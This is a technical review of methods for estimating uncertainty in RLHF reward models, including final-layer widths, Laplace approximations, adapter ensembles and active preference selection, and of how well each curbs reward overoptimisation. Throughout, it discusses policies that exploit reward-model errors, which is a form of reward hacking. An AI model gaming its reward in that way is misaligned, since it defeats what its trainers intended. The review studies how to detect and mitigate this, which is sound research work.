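Zhang, Ton and colleagues, who developed AdvPO, tested the final-layer width on a Llama reward model with 7 billion parameters. They used a larger reward model, with 13 billion parameters, in place of human judgement. The two preference datasets were Anthropic HH (dialogues with an assistant) and TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts). The larger model relabelled half of each dataset, and the researchers then mislabelled 30% of the pairs at random. The 7B model trained on these labels reached 69% accuracy on held-out HH pairs and 76% on TL;DR.

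Next they trained a policy against the 7B model's score for 1,500 steps. To provoke overoptimisation, they removed the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Every 10 steps they logged the policy's responses, with both models' rewards and the final-layer width. On both datasets, the width rose as the gap between the two rewards grew.

This is a useful warning signal, but the gap and the width both grow during the run, as might response length or anything else that changes steadily. Also, if feature collapse has pushed the embeddings towards a single line, the width rises with the score, whether or not the score is right. A stricter test would compare responses with equal scores from the same stage of training and check whether the more overrated ones have wider error bars.

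Zhang, Ton and colleagues also tried a Gaussian process on the same embeddings, using 2,000 randomly chosen training examples and a kernel based on the distance between embeddings. On HH, its uncertainty behaved much like the final-layer width. On TL;DR, its uncertainty rose sharply between steps 100 and 500, when the two rewards still agreed, while the final-layer width did not. This rise may have been a false alarm because the Gaussian process used so little of the training data, or the responses may already have been unfamiliar without yet being overrated.

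The comparison with ensembles mixes the effects of uncertainty method and model size. On TL;DR, the disagreement among three 3B reward models did not rise steadily with the gap, and five 3B models did no better. Zhang, Ton and colleagues suggest that the 3B models were too small to capture the preferences well, which would be a weakness of small models rather than of ensembles. They also seem to have compared every method with the errors of the same 7B model. If so, the 3B ensemble's disagreement was used to predict the errors of a model outside the ensemble.

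They also included an ensemble of three 7B models, which removes the size difference, but they claim an advantage only over ensembles of similar total size. Computing the final-layer width for one of the 3B models would have helped separate the two effects. If that width had also failed on TL;DR, model size would be the more likely cause.

With the same penalty on each response, policies trained with the final-layer width beat those trained with the 3B ensemble, winning 39.5% of comparisons and losing 31% on HH, and winning 64% and losing 26% on TL;DR, though the reward models again differed in size. Zhang, Ton and colleagues list as a limitation that they "only considered constructing uncertainty from the last layer of the reward model", and suggest that intermediate layers might give more accurate estimates.

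Other work also fixes the representation. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies the Laplace approximation to a head of about 512 parameters on a frozen language model, and uses the error bars to choose which comparisons to show annotators. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, derive confidence intervals that allow for differences in annotators' reliability, including annotators who tend to prefer the worse response. They assume that the reward is linear in a known feature vector, such as a pretrained model's embedding, so the intervals don't cover errors in that embedding.

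### Four methods on the same data

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four kinds of error bar without training a policy. One of them uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The reward of a response is then proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which training changed its probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

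| Method | What training changes | What varies in the error bar | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian linear head | final layer | final weights | 32B |
| Ensemble of 20 small heads | two-layer networks on a frozen embedding | weights of the heads | 32B |
| DPO with dropout | whole language model | which embedding entries reach the output layer | 4B |
| Ensemble of 8 adapters | adapters in all layers, plus a linear head each | adapters and heads | 4B |

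Only the adapter ensemble measures representation uncertainty. The dropout method trains the representation, but its error bar comes from randomly deleting entries of the trained embedding.

*RewardUQ* trained the methods on three preference datasets: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs), a Skywork dataset (77,000), and the Tulu 3 mixture (273,000). It tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of chat, safety and reasoning comparisons. Some runs started from Qwen3, a family of general-purpose language models, and others from Skywork-Reward-V2, versions of Qwen3 already fine-tuned as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs.

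When training started from general-purpose models, the two methods that kept the embedding frozen did worse than the two that changed the representation. Starting from Skywork's reward models helped the frozen methods considerably. The Bayesian linear head then scored highest in most settings, though the ensemble of small heads beat it on UltraFeedback. No method was best in every setting, and *RewardUQ* concludes that model size and the starting model mattered most.

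The dropout method helps to explain this pattern, because it beat the frozen methods on the general-purpose models even though its error bar ignores representation uncertainty. At least part of the advantage must therefore have come from learning a better representation, not from measuring uncertainty about it. The Skywork results are consistent with this, since those models had already learned from about 420 times as many comparisons as UltraFeedback contains. These results suggest that a frozen embedding from a well-trained reward model is good enough for ordinary test pairs.

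### What the RewardUQ scores measure

*RewardUQ* gives each response an interval and calls a comparison confident if the two intervals don't overlap. If a is the accuracy, C₊ the share of all pairs that a model ranks confidently and correctly, and C₋ the share that it ranks confidently and wrongly, the main score is

C₊ / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − C₋ / ((1 − a) + 0.2a)

A model with 80% accuracy and no error bars scores 0.40, because all its predictions count as confident. If error bars leave it confidently right on 50% of pairs and confidently wrong on 5%, the score rises to 0.46. A model with 90% accuracy and no error bars scores 0.62, so a better starting model can score higher on accuracy alone. *RewardUQ* does report higher accuracy for the Skywork models.

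Two further measures concern calibration. The expected calibration error is the average difference between the predicted probability of a preference and its observed frequency, and it was below 0.1 for Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The second measure applies to the upper and lower bounds on that probability, and penalises a bound only when the observed frequency, averaged over a group of similar predictions, falls outside it. This error stayed below 0.01 for the same models and was typically below 0.04 across all settings, but it rose sharply for the ensemble of small heads on the Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters.

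Low values on the second measure don't show that the intervals are wide enough, because even zero-length intervals get a perfect score if the predictions are calibrated. The Bayesian linear head's intervals are very narrow. *RewardUQ* omits the weights p(1 − p), which are at most 1/4, from its precision matrix and then multiplies the resulting width by 0.5. In directions that the data cover well, the interval therefore extends at most a quarter of a Laplace standard deviation on either side of the estimate.

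In other directions, the intervals can be much too wide for a comparison. The precision matrix correctly uses the difference between the two embeddings in each pair, but the test for overlap uses a separate width for each response. For example, with λ = 0.01 and 100 training pairs whose embeddings differ by (0, 1), two new responses with embeddings (1, 1) and (1, 0) each get a width of about 10. Almost all of that width comes from the first entry, which is the same within every training pair. After multiplication by 0.5, the intervals overlap unless the rewards differ by more than 10. But the first entry cancels when the two responses are compared, so the width for the difference in their rewards is 0.1. *RewardUQ* limits a similar problem in its ensembles by penalising scores far from zero, because each member could otherwise add its own arbitrary constant to every reward.

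RewardBench also contains no responses from a policy trained against the reward model being tested. *RewardUQ* leaves out policy training to separate the quality of the error bars from the effects of reinforcement learning. The results therefore cover fixed test pairs, where representation uncertainty probably matters less than on responses found by optimisation.

### Laplace error bars over adapters

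An error bar computed from the gradient with respect to adapter weights includes some representation uncertainty. In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 70-million-parameter reward model with low-rank adapters, using labels from a 7B reward model. They then applied the Laplace approximation to the adapter weights alone, treating the frozen weights as known.

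They tested the error bars with best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. A 1.4B policy wrote 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Choosing the best of all 12,500 corresponds to a Kullback-Leibler divergence of about 8.4 from the original policy. Without a penalty, the 7B model's reward eventually fell as n grew. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation or variance considerably reduced this overoptimisation. The penalty also grew with n, as expected if selection favours unfamiliar responses.

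Averaging several reward models trained from different seeds also beat the single model, and adding Laplace penalties to the average improved the results further, so a penalty helps beyond averaging alone. The plain ensemble didn't use the disagreement among its members, so these results don't show that Laplace error bars are better than ensemble disagreement.

The two penalties performed similarly, though the variance may have done slightly better at small n, possibly because best-of-n compares responses to the same prompt, which may share much of their uncertainty. If a prompt contributes a standard deviation of 10 to every response, and two responses independently add 0.1 and 1, their total standard deviations differ by only 0.05. Their variances differ by 0.99, just as they would without the shared part. A larger multiplier could restore the difference between the standard deviations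 for one prompt, but it would be wrong for prompts with a different amount of shared uncertainty.

Yang and colleagues did not test a version that varied only the final weights, so the benefit might not require adapter gradients. Their reward model was also a hundredth the size of the 7B models in the AdvPO experiments. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) provides a suitable design for the missing test. It fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on common-sense reasoning questions and applied the Laplace approximation to the same trained model, once to all the adapter weights and once to only those in the output layer. A reward-model version would need to test on responses from an optimised policy instead of question answering.

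### Ensembles with shared and separate representations

Disagreement within an ensemble can reveal representation uncertainty only if the members have different representations. If several linear heads share a frozen embedding and train to convergence on the same comparisons with a ridge penalty, they reach the same weights because the loss has a single minimum. They therefore agree on every response, even unusual ones. Random starting weights make a difference only if training stops early or the penalty pulls each head towards its own starting point. Even then, each head gives the same score to any two responses that share an embedding.

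Separate adapters give each member its own embedding, so the disagreement can include the large and combined weight changes that both widths miss. It is less clear whether this helps in practice. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared three designs in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, each with three members based on a 7B Llama model. The first shared one trained network and had separate linear heads, the second added a separate adapter for each member, and the third used separate networks.

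In best-of-n sampling, the adapters and the separate networks gave the highest win rates. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn questions, the average scores were 4.20 ± 0.10 with separate heads, 4.35 ± 0.12 with adapters and 4.16 ± 0.14 with separate networks. These differences are about as large as the uncertainty in them. It is also unclear how the score for separate networks was obtained, since MT-Bench was meant to test policies after reinforcement learning, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues say they could not run reinforcement learning with three separate networks.

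The adapter design also used its data differently, training the shared network on one preference dataset and the adapters on another, whereas the design with separate heads trained on both datasets together. The main results use the average score, and subtracting the standard deviation performed about the same, so they are evidence more about the accuracy of an averaged reward than about the quality of an error bar. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also report that the separate linear heads on a shared, fine-tuned encoder in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) perform about as well as a full ensemble. Separate representations therefore have no consistent advantage in these studies.

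Averaging an ensemble's rewards provides little protection if one member makes a large mistake. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares averaging with taking the lowest reward and with subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. If three members give rewards of 1, 1 and 7, the average is 3 and the lowest is 1. The variance is 8, so subtracting half of it from the average gives −1. But if all three members wrongly give 7, the variance is zero and all three methods give 7.

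*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) provides the clearest evidence that disagreement among adapters is useful. It trained the adapters to differ, yet a policy trained on their average reward still overoptimised significantly. On a summarisation task with four random seeds, penalising the disagreement eliminated this overoptimisation. The final policy scored lower on the ensemble but higher on the reference reward model. The paper suggests that the penalty may also have restricted exploration of good but unfamiliar responses.

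A penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point can have a similar effect without measuring reward uncertainty. *Helping or Herding* (2023) varied both this penalty and the size of the reward models, so its results can be used to compare the two approaches. The table gives rewards after reinforcement learning on a helpfulness task, with ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning.

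| Divergence penalty | How the scores were combined | Base models | Large models | XL models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | average | 0.041 | 2.204 | 2.476 |
| 0.025 | average minus standard deviation | 0.240 | 2.188 | 2.401 |
| 0.05 | average | 1.503 | 2.089 | 2.148 |
| 0.05 | average minus standard deviation | 1.585 | 1.978 | 2.118 |

With the smallest models and the weaker divergence penalty, subtracting the standard deviation raised the reward by 0.20. Doubling the divergence penalty instead raised it by 1.46, and using the next larger models raised it by 2.16. For the two larger sizes, subtracting the standard deviation slightly lowered the reward. These differences suggest that model size may explain much of the result of AdvPO's comparison of a 7B model with 3B ensembles.

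*Helping or Herding* also tested ensembles whose members were pretrained separately, so they did not share a starting representation. With the XL models, a divergence penalty of 0.01 and plain averaging, the reward was 2.651, compared with 2.562 for members that differed only in fine-tuning. Pretraining several networks takes a lot of compute for such a small gain. Yang and colleagues recount that the members of these ensembles could still be overoptimised at the same time. Even changing all the weights doesn't expose an error that every member learns from the same data.

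### Gradient features for choosing comparisons

Gradient features of language models have mainly been tested for choosing which responses annotators should compare. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) adapts the theory of neural dueling bandits to DPO. It computes the width of each candidate pair's gradient difference and selects the pairs with the largest widths for labeling.

The experiments tested Gemma-2B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-2-7B on summarisation and long-form question answering. To save memory, they used the gradients of rank-128 adapters, projected to 8,192 dimensions. Each round began with 1,000 prompts and three responses to each, giving 3,000 possible pairs. The method chose 50 of these pairs for labelling and then trained the language model on them. A public reward model labelled the pairs in place of human annotators and also judged the final responses.

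Policies trained on pairs chosen by ActiveDPO generally earned higher average rewards than those trained on random pairs or on pairs chosen by two earlier methods, though in one setting the methods performed similarly by the last round. One of the earlier methods, active preference optimisation (APO), resembles a final-layer baseline because it assumes a reward that is linear in fixed features. However, APO kept the original responses throughout, while ActiveDPO generated new ones from the improved policy in each round, so the difference in their results might come from fresher responses instead of better features.

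In the experiments, longer responses tend to have shorter gradients, so using the unmodified width to choose comparisons favours short responses. Lin and colleagues corrected for this by scaling every gradient to length 1, which improved the results for Gemma-2B on question answering but made little difference on summarisation, where response lengths vary less. In a pessimistic penalty, the same bias would make short responses look more uncertain and push a policy towards long ones. Scaling removes the bias, but it also discards any real information in the gradient's length, and the method's theorem no longer covers the resulting width.

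Results improved as the number of projected dimensions increased to 8,192, then levelled off, but there were few labelled pairs. Ten rounds of 50 labels would give 500 pairs, which would span at most 500 of the 8,192 dimensions, so a random projection would remove at most about 6% of an unfamiliar pair's squared width on average. With 100,000 comparisons, the reduction could be much larger.

Choosing pairs to label is also easier than bounding an error. An overly large width for one pair wastes one label, and even poorly scaled widths can help if they select varied pairs. Lin and colleagues measured the trained policy's reward, not whether the true reward gap lay within the predicted error.

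### The nearest comparison on one reward model

A limited literature search found no study that computes final-layer and full-gradient confidence widths for the same reward model and checks which better predicts its errors. The nearest is *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which compares changes to the final-layer weights with changes to all the weights of one reward model. It concerns the advantage of a response, which is its reward relative to the average reward of the responses sampled with it. Reinforcement learning makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, so a sign error trains the policy in the wrong direction.

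To first order, the smallest change in the weights that brings the advantage to zero has length

|A| / |∇A|

where ∇A is the gradient of the advantage. Including all the weights adds entries to the gradient, so this distance can never be longer than it is for the final weights alone. The proof is the same addition of squares that makes the full-gradient width at least as large as the final-layer width.

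The ranking of responses can still change. Suppose two responses each have an advantage of 1 and a final-layer gradient of length 0.5. If only the final weights change, the smallest change that reverses the sign of either advantage has length 2. If the gradient for the earlier weights has length 0.5 for the first response and 5 for the second, the smallest such changes across all weights have lengths 1.41 and 0.20. Adding independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every weight would then preserve the sign with probability 99.8% for the first response but only 65% for the second.

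*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* checked the rankings empirically. Responses that were more robust to changes in the final weights also tended to keep their sign when all the weights changed. This supports using the final layer to estimate sensitivity with less compute. But there can be exceptions, like the second response in the example, and training may push the policy towards them. The paper hypothesises that misleading patterns have large gradients, because the reward model may base their high scores on fragile computations. If so, including the earlier weights could matter most for the responses that cause overoptimisation.

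The distances also contain no precision matrix, so they treat all directions in weight space as equally uncertain, including those that thousands of comparisons have determined. A familiar response with a long gradient can therefore look less reliable than an unfamiliar one with a short gradient. A reward estimate that is robust to changed weights may still be inaccurate, since every plausible set of weights may share an error. Testing the two widths would require precision matrices built from the training comparisons and a reference reward for responses from an optimised policy.

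The AdvPO experiments would be a suitable setting and would require moderate compute. The HH reward model was trained on about 76,500 comparisons, or 153,000 responses. At the 0.11 seconds per text that Li and colleagues needed for a 7B model, computing projected gradients for these responses would take about five hours on one GPU. If Zhang, Ton and colleagues logged one batch of 64 responses every 10 steps, the gradients for the whole policy run would take about 20 more minutes.
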